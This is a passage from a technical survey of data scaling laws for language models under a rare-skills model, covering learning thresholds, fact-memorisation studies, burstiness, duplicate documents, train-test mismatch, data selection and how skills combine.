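Training time $T$ has to grow slightly faster than the number of examples $D$. Nam and colleagues show that unfinished training adds an error of order at most $D\,e^{-4\eta S T/D}$. If $T$ is a fixed multiple of $D$, the exponential is constant and this bound does not shrink. If $T$ is a large enough multiple of $D\log D$, the bound falls faster than $D^{-\beta}$. Their condition, $T \gg D(\log D)^{1+\varepsilon}$ for some positive $\varepsilon$, guarantees this for any learning rate.

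Multiplying two parameters produces the S-shaped growth but does not affect the data exponent. Nam and colleagues get the same exponent when they replace $a_k b_k$ with a single coefficient. The result does depend on the learner already having the right candidate function for every skill and only needing to switch it on. They compare this to language models learning a task from a few examples in a prompt, and speculate that the built-in functions can represent part of what pretraining achieves. If so, one-example learning would describe a pretrained model better than one that has not been pretrained.

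### When the learner has to find the rule

A new network has no skill functions, so it has to learn them from examples. In the network experiments of Nam and colleagues, three of 32 bits determined the answer, which allows $\binom{32}{3} = 4{,}960$ possible sets of positions. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, because a wrong set gives the right answer half the time. After about 12 examples, one wrong set remains on average, because $2^{12}$ is 4,096. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong set remains is about 1 in 200.

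Their network, which had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and was trained for 500,000 steps, needed far more examples. When they first trained it on a single puzzle, it needed about 800 to learn the rule. That figure also roughly predicted when each skill appeared in a network trained on five puzzles with $\alpha = 0.6$. A learner that checked every candidate would need about a sixty-fifth as many examples, so the data contained enough information to identify the rule long before gradient descent found it.

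To describe this behaviour, Nam and colleagues extended their model. They split each skill function into $D_c$ components and let the learner fit a coefficient for each one. With fewer than $D_c$ examples of a skill, many combinations of coefficients fit the data, and training from a small starting point finds the smallest one. A fraction $1 - d_k/D_c$ of the skill's loss then remains, and it disappears once $d_k$ reaches $D_c$. For the strength of a partly learned skill they give

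$$R_k = S\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - d_k/D_c}\right).$$

This formula appears to contain a mistake. It converts loss into strength using a relation that holds only if the learned function is an exact multiple of $g_k$, but a partly fitted function also contains unrelated errors. Calculating the strength directly from the paper's solution gives $S\,d_k/D_c$ on average. With $D_c = 800$ and 400 examples, this is half the full strength, while the published formula gives 29%. The formula for the remaining loss is unaffected.

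At small counts, the network's skill strength stays close to zero and then rises more abruptly than the published formula predicts. Nam and colleagues suggest that the network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise among the examples of common ones. The corrected curve rises even earlier than the published one, which widens the disagreement, so 800 is a rough figure. The abrupt rise supports a simpler description, in which a network learns almost nothing about a skill below some number of examples and nearly all of it above that number.

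### The loss curve with an example threshold

Call that number the example threshold, $\tau$. Michaud and colleagues find the last skill that the learner masters by setting its expected number of occurrences to $\tau$ instead of 1. Solving $D\,p_n = \tau$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{AD}{\tau}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)},$$

and the tail beyond rank $n$ is proportional to $(D/\tau)^{-\beta}$. A threshold of 100 therefore acts roughly as if the training set were a hundredth of its size. The exponent stays at $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Zou and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any fixed threshold.

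We can also calculate the constant. If a skill occurs $v$ times on average, the number of occurrences follows a Poisson distribution to a good approximation, and the probability of fewer than $\tau$ occurrences is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\tau-1} \frac{e^{-v}v^j}{j!}.$$

One-example learning has only the first term, $e^{-v}$. Putting the whole sum into the integral for the unseen mass and dividing by the one-example result gives

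$$\frac{\text{loss with threshold } \tau}{\text{loss with threshold } 1} = \frac{\Gamma(\tau+\beta)}{\Gamma(\tau)\,\Gamma(1+\beta)}.$$

When $\tau$ is a whole number above 1, this ratio equals the product $(1+\beta)(1+\beta/2)\cdots(1+\beta/(\tau-1))$. For $\tau = 2$ the product is $1+\beta$, the factor for a learner that ignores skills it has seen only once. Raising the ratio to the power $1/\beta$ gives the factor by which the data must grow to bring the loss back down to the one-example level.

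| Threshold $\tau$ | Loss ratio, $\alpha = 1$ | Data for equal loss, $\alpha = 1$ | Loss ratio, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Data for equal loss, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 times | 1.09 | 2.6 times |
| 10 | 3.5 | 12.4 times | 1.29 | 15.8 times |
| 100 | 11.3 | 127 times | 1.59 | 165 times |
| 1,000 | 35.7 | 1,273 times | 1.96 | 1,657 times |

The simple argument predicts that a learner with a threshold of 100 examples needs 100 times as much data as a one-example learner to reach the same loss. The exact figure is 127 for $\alpha = 1$, because the simple argument overstates the one-example learner's loss by 13% but is nearly exact for a large threshold. When $\alpha = 0.1$, even a threshold of 1,000 only doubles the loss, but undoing that increase takes over 1,600 times the data.

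A high threshold also delays the start of the power law. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1{,}000$, learning even the most common skill takes a training set of about 10,600 examples. With $\alpha = 1$, $\tau = 100$ and 10,000 examples, the learner has mastered only about eight skills, although 138 have appeared in the data. Learning the eighth removes more than a tenth of the remaining loss, so the loss falls in visible steps. The power law describes the loss well only after the learner has mastered many skills.

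The boundary between learned and unlearned skills also narrows. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau = 100$, a skill at rank $0.9n$ falls short of the threshold about 2% of the time, and one at rank $1.12n$ reaches it about 2% of the time. With one-example learning, the corresponding range extended from about $n/2$ to beyond $2n$.

### Gradual learning and noisy labels

Many skills improve gradually, without any sharp threshold. Let $Q(v)$ be the average fraction of a skill's loss that remains when the skill occurs $v$ times on average. The same change of variable as before gives

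$$L(D) - L_\infty \;\propto\; D^{-\beta}\int_0^\infty v^{\beta-1}\,Q(v)\,dv.$$

The integral does not depend on $D$, so if it is finite, the shape of a single skill's learning curve affects only the constant, not the exponent $\beta$. The integral is finite if $Q(v)$ falls faster than $v^{-\beta}$. If $Q(v)$ falls more slowly, as $v^{-s}$ with $s$ below $\beta$, the slow improvement of common skills dominates the loss and the data exponent becomes $s$.

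Learning is gradual when labels are noisy. Hutter considers items whose label is 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Copying one remembered label works poorly here, so the learner predicts the average of the labels it has seen for the item. The randomness in the labels contributes to the floor $L_\infty$, and the rest of the loss comes from error in the estimated average.

The average of $j$ labels for an item has a squared error equal to the variance of one label divided by $j$. This error falls as $1/v$, where $v$ is the expected number of examples of the item. Since $\beta$ is always below 1, the loss still falls with exponent $\beta$. Absolute error falls only as $v^{-1/2}$, which adds a $D^{-1/2}$ term to the loss. When $\alpha$ is below 1, $\beta$ is below 1/2 and the loss exponent is still $\beta$. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the $D^{-1/2}$ term dominates and the loss exponent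 is 1/2.

When the list of skills is finite, the loss eventually falls exponentially if there is no noise. Hutter shows that with noise the squared loss cannot fall faster than $1/D$, because the learner keeps refining its averages even for items it has seen many times.

### How many exposures language models need

We can measure the threshold $\tau$ for facts by adding invented ones to the training text a known number of times and testing whether the model recalls them. Most studies that do this count exposures, which are the times the model trains on a statement of the fact, whereas $\tau$ counts occurrences in the training set. In a run that makes ten passes over the data, 100 occurrences give 1,000 exposures.

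*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, climbing quickly up to about 300 and levelling off around 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier reported near-perfect memorisation after 1,000 exposures in a more artificial setting. Although one sentence can fully state such a fact, small models trained from scratch needed hundreds of exposures to recall it reliably.

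Some facts take far fewer examples. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps with questions about real entities. The model learned 8% of the facts that occurred only 1 to 10 times, and it forgot 5.2% of the facts that occurred more than 1,000 times. The study counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so a few of the successes on rare facts may have been lucky guesses.

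Counts from natural text can make learning look slower than it is. Older studies often counted the documents that mentioned an entity, but many documents that mention a person don't include that person's birthplace. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests that this may explain why such studies reported much slower learning. The general link between frequency and recall is still well supported. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found it in many languages, from early in training.

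The number of examples needed also depends on what counts as recall. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters either on repeated statements of a fact or on varied examples of it. The models trained on repetition scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. They often gave approximately correct answers, but did worse than the models trained on varied examples on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with another. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes controlled studies in which models could answer questions about a fact only if pretraining had presented it in several wordings. Identical copies of a statement may therefore teach a model much less than the same number of differently worded sentences.

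For these reasons, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) plots recall against the number of encounters instead of looking for the moment at which a model learns a fact. If recall is a fair measure of the loss removed, this plot gives $1 - Q(v)$ in the notation used here, which can go directly into the integral without choosing a threshold.

The curve also shifts with model size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked 8,913 of the answers against bibliographic databases. Reference quality followed an S-shaped curve in a combination of the logarithms of model size and the number of published works on the topic. These two explained 60% of the variance across 16 models from four families. Ten times as many works on a topic raised the 0-to-1 quality score by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters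 raised it by about 0.22 within the Llama family. The number of works is only a proxy for training frequency, so the study can't supply a value of $\tau$, but it suggests that any such value applies to one model size.

### When rarer skills need more examples

So far every skill has had the same threshold, or at least the same learning curve. Suppose instead that the threshold rises with rank as $\tau_k = \tau_1 k^\gamma$. The last skill learned now satisfies

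$$D\,A\,n^{-(1+\alpha)} = \tau_1\,n^\gamma,$$

so $n$ is proportional to $D^{1/(1+\alpha+\gamma)}$. Putting this into the tail $n^{-\alpha}$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha+\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the skill at rank 100 needs ten times as many examples as the skill at rank 10, so the data exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the rank, the exponent stays at 1/2.

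Rare skills could also be easier to learn. Someone who has learned four programming languages needs fewer examples to learn a fifth, and a network might likewise reuse what it has learned from common skills. Then $\gamma$ is negative and the exponent is larger. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, the exponent is 2/3.

A loss curve alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. A data exponent of 1/3 is consistent with both $\alpha = 0.5$ with equal thresholds and $\alpha = 1$ with $\gamma = 1$. Inferring skill frequencies from a measured loss curve therefore also requires an assumption about difficulty.

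Some evidence suggests that rare facts are harder for language models to learn. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the training of existing models on documents with updated facts. The strongest predictor of whether a model learned the new facts about an entity was how often that entity had appeared in the original pretraining data. The models learned little or nothing about rare entities, and they never acquired the facts about some entities. They did learn facts about common entities, but those gains soon faded.

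Forgetting is one possible cause. *Facts in Stats* reports an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which each exposure to an invented fact slightly raised the probability the model gave it, but the gain decayed unless the fact appeared again. In a single pass over the data, a skill appears on average once every $1/p_k$ examples, however large the training set is. If the gain disappears completely between appearances, training longer on the same data mixture never teaches the skill.

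*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case in which the number of exposures fails to predict learning. The experiments mixed biographies of invented people into web text and varied the biographies' share of the mixture. At a 40% share, a model with 410 million parameters recalled about 80% of the facts after roughly 100 exposures to each biography. At a 20% share and with four times the training, it recalled almost nothing after about 200 exposures to each. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing at the 20% share after about 3,000 exposures.

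When biographies made up more than 40% of the training data, the number of steps the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach a given accuracy grew linearly with the inverse of their share, as it would if the model needed a fixed number of exposures. Below 40%, it grew much faster. At a share of 25%, training to 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as even an exponential extrapolation from the higher shares predicted. If the skills in a power-law list behaved this way, with the necessary data growing exponentially in $1/p_k$, the loss would fall only as a power of $\log D$.

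Gu and colleagues attribute the effect to limited capacity, since a small model lowers its loss more by using its parameters for web text than for rare biographies. Larger models learned the biographies at lower shares of the training data. Keeping only a random subset of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often, also led the models to memorise more biographies in total.

We can check whether one threshold fits all skills by taking skills of very different frequencies and plotting the remaining loss on each against its number of training examples. If the curves coincide, $\gamma$ is close to zero and the formula $\beta = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$ applies. If the curves for rarer skills lie further to the right, we can estimate $\gamma$ as the slope of a log-log plot of the number of examples at which each skill is half learned against the skill's rank. In the parity experiment of Nam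 and colleagues, a threshold of about 800 examples roughly fitted all five skills, although the first was 13 times as common as the fifth. Those puzzles were designed to be equally hard, but we can't assume that the skills in ordinary text are.

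## Checking how the training data was sampled

The derivation of the loss curve assumes that training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that test examples come from the same distribution. Text from the web breaks each of these assumptions to some degree, and Hutter calculates the curve only for data that meets them. The formulas below cover other kinds of sampling. We derive them from the same sum, except where we name a source.

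The assumption of independent draws fails when one occurrence of a skill makes another nearby more likely. Repetition alone doesn't violate any of these assumptions, because independent draws often repeat common skills and the formula for the unseen mass already accounts for this.

### Skills that appear in groups

A page about falconry may call for the same knowledge twenty times, and the next thousand pages not once. Suppose that the occurrences of every skill come in groups of $m$, while each skill keeps its overall frequency $p_k$. A training set of $D$ examples then contains only $D/m$ separate groups. The probability that it lacks skill $k$ is $(1-p_k)^{D/m}$, and the unseen mass becomes

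$$U_m(D) = U(D/m) \approx m^{\beta}\,U(D).$$

Grouping raises the whole loss curve without changing its slope. In the worked case with $\alpha = 1$ and 10,000 examples, groups of 100 raise the loss tenfold, from 0.0069 to 0.069. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they raise it by only 52%, but undoing the increase still takes 100 times as much data.

Groups in real text vary in size, so $m$ for a skill should be its total number of occurrences divided by the number of documents that contain it, because the training set lacks the skill only if it includes none of those documents. Taking one paragraph from each of many documents reduces the grouping, but shuffling the training examples doesn't, since the same documents remain in the set.

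Grouping does less harm when a skill takes many examples to learn. With $\alpha = 1$, a threshold of 100 examples and independent draws, the loss is 11.3 times what it would be if one example were enough. If occurrences come in groups of 100, a single group reaches the threshold and the loss is 10 times that level. Grouping therefore lowers the loss slightly in this case, provided that 100 occurrences in one document are as useful for learning as 100 in separate documents.

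The slope changes if rarer skills form larger groups. If the group size $m$ grows with rank as $k^\gamma$, the effect is the same as when the number of examples needed to learn a skill rises with rank, and the data exponent is again $\alpha/(1+\alpha+\gamma)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A group can't be longer than its document, so $m$ eventually stops growing and the slope returns to $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

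Grouping also breaks Turing's estimate of the unseen mass. The estimate depends on skills that occur exactly once, so if every skill in the training set appears at least twice, it is zero however large the unseen mass is. Leaving out whole documents fixes this. The estimate is then the number of examples whose skill appears in no other document, divided by $D$.

### How strongly words cluster

Linguists call this clustering burstiness and have measured it for words. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, studied about 200 million words from an internet discussion group about evolution and creationism. They recorded the distances between successive uses of each of the 2,128 words that occurred more than 10,000 times. "Theory" and "also" each occur about once in 820 words there, but "theory" comes in bursts while "also" is spread fairly evenly.

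Altmann and colleagues describe the probability that the gap between successive uses of a word exceeds $t$ words as $e^{-a t^w}$, a stretched exponential. Random placement gives $w = 1$, and a smaller $w$ means stronger clustering. They found $w = 0.85$ for "also", $w = 0.46$ for "theory" and values between 0.2 and 0.9 across the whole vocabulary.

When $w = 0.5$, which is close to the value for "theory", the probability that a word never appears in a stretch of text where we expect it $v$ times is $(1+\sqrt{2v})\,e^{-\sqrt{2v}}$. This is 59% for $v = 1$ and 18% for $v = 5$, compared with 37% and 0.7% if the word were placed at random. If every skill clustered this strongly, the loss would be 60% higher for $\alpha = 1$ and 7% higher for $\alpha = 0.1$, without changing the slope in either case, which is about the same effect as groups of two or three.

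Whether the slope changes depends on $\gamma$, and the evidence about $\gamma$ is weaker. In the discussion group, rarer words tended to be burstier, but frequency explained less of the variation in $w$ (26%) than the type of meaning did (32%). Names and common nouns were burstier than words such as "believe" or "hence". Even the rarest of the words studied occurred about once in 20,000 words, which is common by the standards of the theory.

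*Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) reports that rarer words vary more in frequency across texts, relative to their average frequency. Some of this increase would occur even under independent sampling, because small counts fluctuate more relative to their average. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) similarly recommends a minimum number of occurrences before relying on a burstiness index.

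A direct measurement would use two counts for each item, its total occurrences and the number of documents that contain it. *A statistical significance testing approach for measuring term burstiness* (2023) bases its test on these counts. It contrasts "boycott", which is concentrated in a few articles about consumer activism, with "somewhat", which appears throughout. Dividing an item's total occurrences by the number of documents that contain it gives $m$, and the slope of $m$ against rank on a log-log plot gives $\gamma$.

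An older measure, which *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) attributes to Katz, averages a word's occurrences over only the texts that contain it at least twice. It overstates $m$ for any word that often appears only once in a text.

### Duplicate documents

If a corpus contains $m$ copies of every document, a one-example learner learns nothing from the extra copies, and the loss is again $m^\beta$ times what the same number of distinct documents would give. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, gives an idea of $m$ for web text. Removing exact copies cut its pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated filler text cut it to 9.7 billion, so $m$ was roughly 4. Replacing the copies with fresh text would halve the loss for $\alpha = 1$ and cut it by 12% for $\alpha = 0.1$. Deleting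 the copies without replacing them saves computation but adds no skills.

Duplication rates depend heavily on the source and on the method of counting. *K2-V2* (2025), another model report, found that about 17% of documents were exact duplicates, but that figure came from a local first pass before a global search across 99 snapshots of the web archive Common Crawl. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) found that near-duplicates made up only 0.225% of the text in a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918.

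Even that search missed some overlap. It used MinHash, which compares compact fingerprints of the word sequences in each document, and had a 77% chance of detecting a pair exactly at the chosen similarity threshold. A separate check of 2,944 documents sampled for evaluation found that about 6% had at least half their content in the training data. More recent pipelines, such as the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), use MinHash only to propose candidate pairs and then compare those pairs token by token, but allow some false matches in order to run faster.

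Duplicates can also bend a measured curve. Suppose a collection holds four copies of every document, and we measure the loss after training on random subsets of it. A 1% subset rarely contains two copies of the same document, so 98.5% of its documents are distinct, compared with only 25% in the full collection. The small subsets follow the curve for independent sampling, and a line fitted to their losses predicts a loss for the full collection that is too low by a factor of $4^\beta$. Removing duplicates before taking the subsets avoids this error.

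In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn with replacement from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. The loss of the smaller models followed the usual scaling trend even with small pools. The larger models were trained on more data, so their training data contained more repeats, and they did increasingly worse than the trend predicted.

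To explain the bend, Kazdan and colleagues put a reduced sample size into Hutter's curve. For a pool of $K$ documents their formula amounts to

$$L - L_\infty \;\propto\; D^{-\beta}\left(1 + \rho\,\frac{D}{K}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the training updates from two documents with the same meaning are. Once $D$ is far above $K$, the loss stops falling. The reduced sample size comes from the variance of averaged updates, however, and Hutter's learner depends only on the number of distinct documents, which is about $K(1-e^{-D/K})$. At $D = K$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\rho = 1$, the formula raises the loss by 41%, while counting distinct documents gives 26%.

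Their larger claim is about documents that say the same thing in different words, such as translations. A text and its translation produced more similar updates in more capable models. Among 190 million educational web documents, those with very similar meanings also became more common much faster than expected once samples exceeded about 10 million documents. In a synthetic corpus, the same thing happened at a tenth of that size. If translations act as copies for strong models, the effective $m$ rises with scale.

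The training runs don't test that claim, because they used exact repeats, which produce identical updates in a model of any size. A second wording of a fact may also teach a model more than an exact copy would.

### A mixture that changes with size

Suppose that the skill frequencies drift during data collection, so that skill $k$ has probability $p_{k,t}$ in example $t$. The training set misses the skill with probability

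$$\prod_{t=1}^{D}(1-p_{k,t}) \approx e^{-D\bar p_k},$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average of these probabilities. Drift within one training set is therefore harmless to a learner that never forgets. Only the average mixture counts.

If the mixture of sources differs between small and large training sets, a line fitted through the results combines the effect of size with the effect of source. For example, if the small sets contain encyclopedia articles and the large ones add forum posts, each point lies on a different curve. Random subsets of the final collection all share the same mixture, so comparing them with the original sets reveals the problem.

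### Different frequencies in training and at test

Let the training frequencies fall as $B\,k^{-(1+a)}$ and the test frequencies as $A\,k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, with the skills in the same order. The training data determines how far down the list the learner gets, so $n = (BD)^{1/(1+a)}$. The test data determines what the remaining skills cost, which is $(A/\alpha)\,n^{-\alpha}$. The data exponent is therefore

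$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{1+a}.$$

A flatter training distribution, with $a$ below $\alpha$, gives a steeper loss curve because more of the examples cover rare skills. With $\alpha = 1$ at test and 10,000 training examples, the loss is 0.0069 for $a = 1$, 0.0022 for $a = 0.5$ and 0.0012 for $a = 0.1$. With only 100 examples, however, the loss is higher for $a = 0.1$ (0.076) than for $a = 1$ (0.069), because too few of the examples cover common skills.

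Zou and colleagues suggest pruning the training data so that its tail becomes lighter, which would raise the exponent if the test data changed in the same way. This formula shows that the exponent falls if the test data stays the same. With $\alpha = 1$ for the test data, pruning the training data to $a = 2$ gives an exponent of 1/3, whereas putting 2 into $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ would give 2/3.

A filter that removes every example of some skills is an extreme mismatch. The total test frequency of those skills sets a floor on the test loss, and adding more filtered data can't lower it. On a log-log plot, the loss curve looks straight at first and then flattens.

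Copies of test examples in the training data have the opposite effect. If a fraction $c$ of the test examples also appears in the training set, a memorising learner's measured loss is $1-c$ times its true loss. A constant $c$ lowers the curve without changing its slope on a log-log plot, but if larger training sets contain more of the test examples, the measured slope is too steep.

None of this covers wrong answers in the training data, because the formula assumes that training and test data differ only in how often they require each skill. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make the same distinction in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They expect language models to tolerate large changes in the kinds of text they see, but to learn a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Copenhagen, if they see it often enough.

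### Choosing examples instead of drawing them at random

The best training set for a one-example learner is a list that shows each skill once, most common first. After $D$ examples the learner knows exactly the $D$ most common skills, and its loss is the tail

$$\frac{A}{\alpha}\,D^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $D = 10{,}000$, this is about 0.00006, compared with 0.0069 for random draws. The first 88 entries on the list would give the same value as 10,000 random examples.

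With $\alpha = 0.1$, the exponent rises only from 0.091 to 0.1, and the loss after 10,000 examples is 0.38 instead of 0.48. About 800 listed examples match 10,000 random ones, but the loss then falls nearly as slowly as it does with random examples. This is because most of the probability lies in rare skills, so even a perfect list has to include a very large number of them.

Keeping one example per skill from a random pool of $P$ examples leaves a number proportional to $P^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, with a loss that falls as $P^{-\beta}$. The scaling exponent is therefore $\alpha$ when measured against the number of examples kept, but still $\beta$ when measured against the number collected. Selection reduces the number of examples used for training, but someone still has to collect the full pool.

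The fraction kept must shrink in proportion to $P^{-\beta}$ as the pool grows to get the steeper slope. At best, keeping a fixed fraction $f$ preserves every skill in the pool, and the loss is then $f^\beta$ times the loss from a random set of the same size. For $\alpha = 1$, keeping the best half lowers the loss curve by 29% without changing its slope.

### Slope and level in experiments

In the rare-skills theory, uniform copying and grouping change the level of the curve, while changing the frequency exponent changes its slope. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes instead that details of the data change only the coefficients of scaling laws, never the exponents. Training on data with several known values of $a$, while keeping the test set fixed, would distinguish between these hypotheses. Most data selection experiments had a more practical aim, and they provide more evidence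 about the level than the slope.

*Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered web text over a range of computing budgets. At every budget, models trained on the 10.3% of documents that one filter kept did better on reasoning and coding than models trained on the usual top tier of web text. They did slightly worse than models trained on the very top tier on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which is consistent with the filter removing some rare knowledge. A stable ranking across budgets suggests that the scaling curves differ in level rather than slope, but curves with different slopes can also keep the same order over a limited range.

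Mohri and colleagues found that the loss curves for filtered and unfiltered text can cross. They took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five standard filters that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text, and trained models for many passes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss. For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text never beat the filtered text in most comparisons. They project that training on the full 240-trillion-token archive would give a lower loss than training on the output of one standard filter at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs.

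The theory predicts such a crossing if filters delete whole skills. But the filtered versions were also much smaller, and they might have performed worse for that reason alone. The crossing happened as compute increased on a fixed pool of data, so it doesn't provide a data exponent.

*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) gives the clearest apparent change in slope. It replaced $d$ examples with about $16\sqrt d$ weighted ones and doubled the exponent. The exponent doubles because it is measured against the size of the compressed set, which grows as the square root of $d$. The compressed set carries the information of all $d$ examples, so all of them must still be collected. Keeping one example per skill also doubles the exponent when $\alpha = 1$, because the number of distinct skills then grows as the square root of the data.

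*FineWeb2* (2025) trained models in several languages on 350 billion tokens before and after removing near-duplicates. Results generally improved, but the size of the change varied widely between languages, with no visible connection to how much text a language had. Each language had only one training length, so the comparison measures how removing near-duplicates affected performance at that length, but not how it affected the rate of improvement with more data.

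In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) tested whether selecting the training data changes the slope of the scaling law. They ranked training images by difficulty and kept the hardest. When they kept a fixed fraction, the error eventually followed a power law with the same exponent as for randomly chosen images. When they kept a smaller fraction of larger datasets, the error fell faster than a power law in the number of images kept. Both results held in their theory of a simple linear classifier and in neural networks trained on images.

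In their theory, the error can fall exponentially, while in the rare-skills theory it can fall no faster than $D^{-\alpha}$. In the linear classifier, every example helps locate the same boundary, so a well-chosen example can rule out a constant fraction of the boundaries still possible. In the rare-skills theory, an example of one skill gives no information about the others.

The gains depended on a good ranking. In the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, when data was plentiful and the ranking was based on a boundary tilted 20 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 46% of the data brought no further benefit, and the curve returned to a power law. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best rankings could discard about 20% of the images without loss. Every ranking the team tested also worsened the imbalance between classes, so they had to partly rebalance them.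 If a ranking discards rare classes, it raises $a$ and makes the curve flatter instead of steeper.

### Effects and checks

The table assumes one-example learning.

| Departure from the assumptions | Effect on the loss curve | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills come in groups of $m$ | Loss $m^\beta$ times higher, same slope | Divide a skill's occurrences by the documents that contain it |
| Groups grow with rank as $k^\gamma$ | Exponent $\alpha/(1+\alpha+\gamma)$ | Plot group size against rank |
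| $m$ copies of every document | Loss $m^\beta$ times higher, same slope | Search for exact and near copies in the full collection |
| Draws repeat a limited pool | Curve flattens | Count distinct documents as the sample grows |
| Mixture differs between small and large sets | Slope unreliable | Compare with random subsets of the final collection |
| Training exponent $a$, test exponent $\alpha$ | Exponent $\alpha/(1+a)$ | Estimate both frequency exponents separately |
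| Filter removes whole skills | Curve reaches a floor | Track the loss on the kinds of text the filter removes |
| One chosen example per skill | Exponent $\alpha$ | Check whether the fraction kept shrinks as the pool grows |

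## Checking whether skills are independent

Even when examples are sampled independently, the skills they call for can depend on one another. The derivation of the loss curve also assumes independent skills, which means three things: each example calls for only one skill; if an example does call for several, the losses from the missing ones add up; and learning one skill makes no other skill easier or harder to learn. Text probably violates all three assumptions, but only some violations change the slope of the loss curve. The formulas below again follow from the sum for the unseen mass, except where we name a source.

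### One skill or several per example

Michaud and colleagues call an example monogenic if the prediction depends on at most one skill, and polygenic if it depends on several. The terms come from genetics, where a single gene determines a monogenic trait such as cystic fibrosis.

To see which kind is more common in text, they used Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes trained on the same text. They recorded the loss of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters on each of about 10 million test tokens. The loss dropped at a single model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic. These curves show how loss changes with model size rather than data, but in the theory both determine how far down the same list of skills a model gets.

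The losses also didn't fall into two groups, as they would if every token depended on one skill that a model either has or lacks. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits. Michaud and colleagues had only one training run per model size, so some of the abrupt drops may be due to chance.

Polygenic examples do little harm to the theory if losses add up. Suppose that each example calls for $m$ skills, drawn separately from the list. A training set of $D$ examples then contains $mD$ calls, and each test example has $m$ chances to hit a missing skill. The loss is

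$$m\,U(mD) \approx m^{1-\beta}\,U(D).$$

With $m = 10$, the loss is 3.2 times higher for $\alpha = 1$ and 8.1 times higher for $\alpha = 0.1$, but the slope is the same. The average loss does not depend on which skills tend to occur together, because the chance that a skill is missing depends only on how many training examples call for it, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

### When an answer needs every skill

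Losses don't add up if one missing skill spoils the whole answer. Suppose that a test question needs $m$ skills, drawn separately from the list, and that $u$ is the unseen mass. The learner has all of them with probability $(1-u)^m$, so its error rate is

$$1-(1-u)^m \approx mu \quad\text{when } mu \text{ is small}.$$

The error rate on questions that need $m$ skills has the same slope as the error rate on questions that need one, but is about $m$ times as high. In the worked case with $\alpha = 1$ and 10,000 training examples, $u$ is 0.0069. The error rate on questions that need ten skills is then 6.7%, close to the 6.9% given by the approximation $mu$.

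The approximation needs many more examples to become accurate when $\alpha$ is small. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the unseen mass after 10,000 examples is 0.48, and a learner fails 99.9% of the ten-skill questions. The unseen mass falls to 0.1 only after about 350 billion examples, and even then the error rate is 65%, while the approximation gives 100%. At exponents like those of language models, the error rate on such questions may therefore not follow a power law at any practical training set size.

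Other ways of combining skills have different effects. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) studies answers that are the NAND of two hidden bits, which is 0 only if both bits are 1. A learner that can work out neither bit has a loss of 0.81 bits, because it knows only that the answer is 1 three times out of four. Working out one bit lowers the loss to 0.5 bits, and working out the other lowers it to zero. The second skill learned therefore lowers the loss more than the first, in whichever order the learner acquires them.

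The table shows the average loss when each of two skills is missing with probability $u$.

| How the skills combine | Loss with one missing | Loss with both missing | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses add up | 1 | 2 | $2u$ |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | $2u - u^2$ |
| NAND of two bits | 0.5 | 0.81 | $u - 0.19u^2$ |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | $u^2$ |

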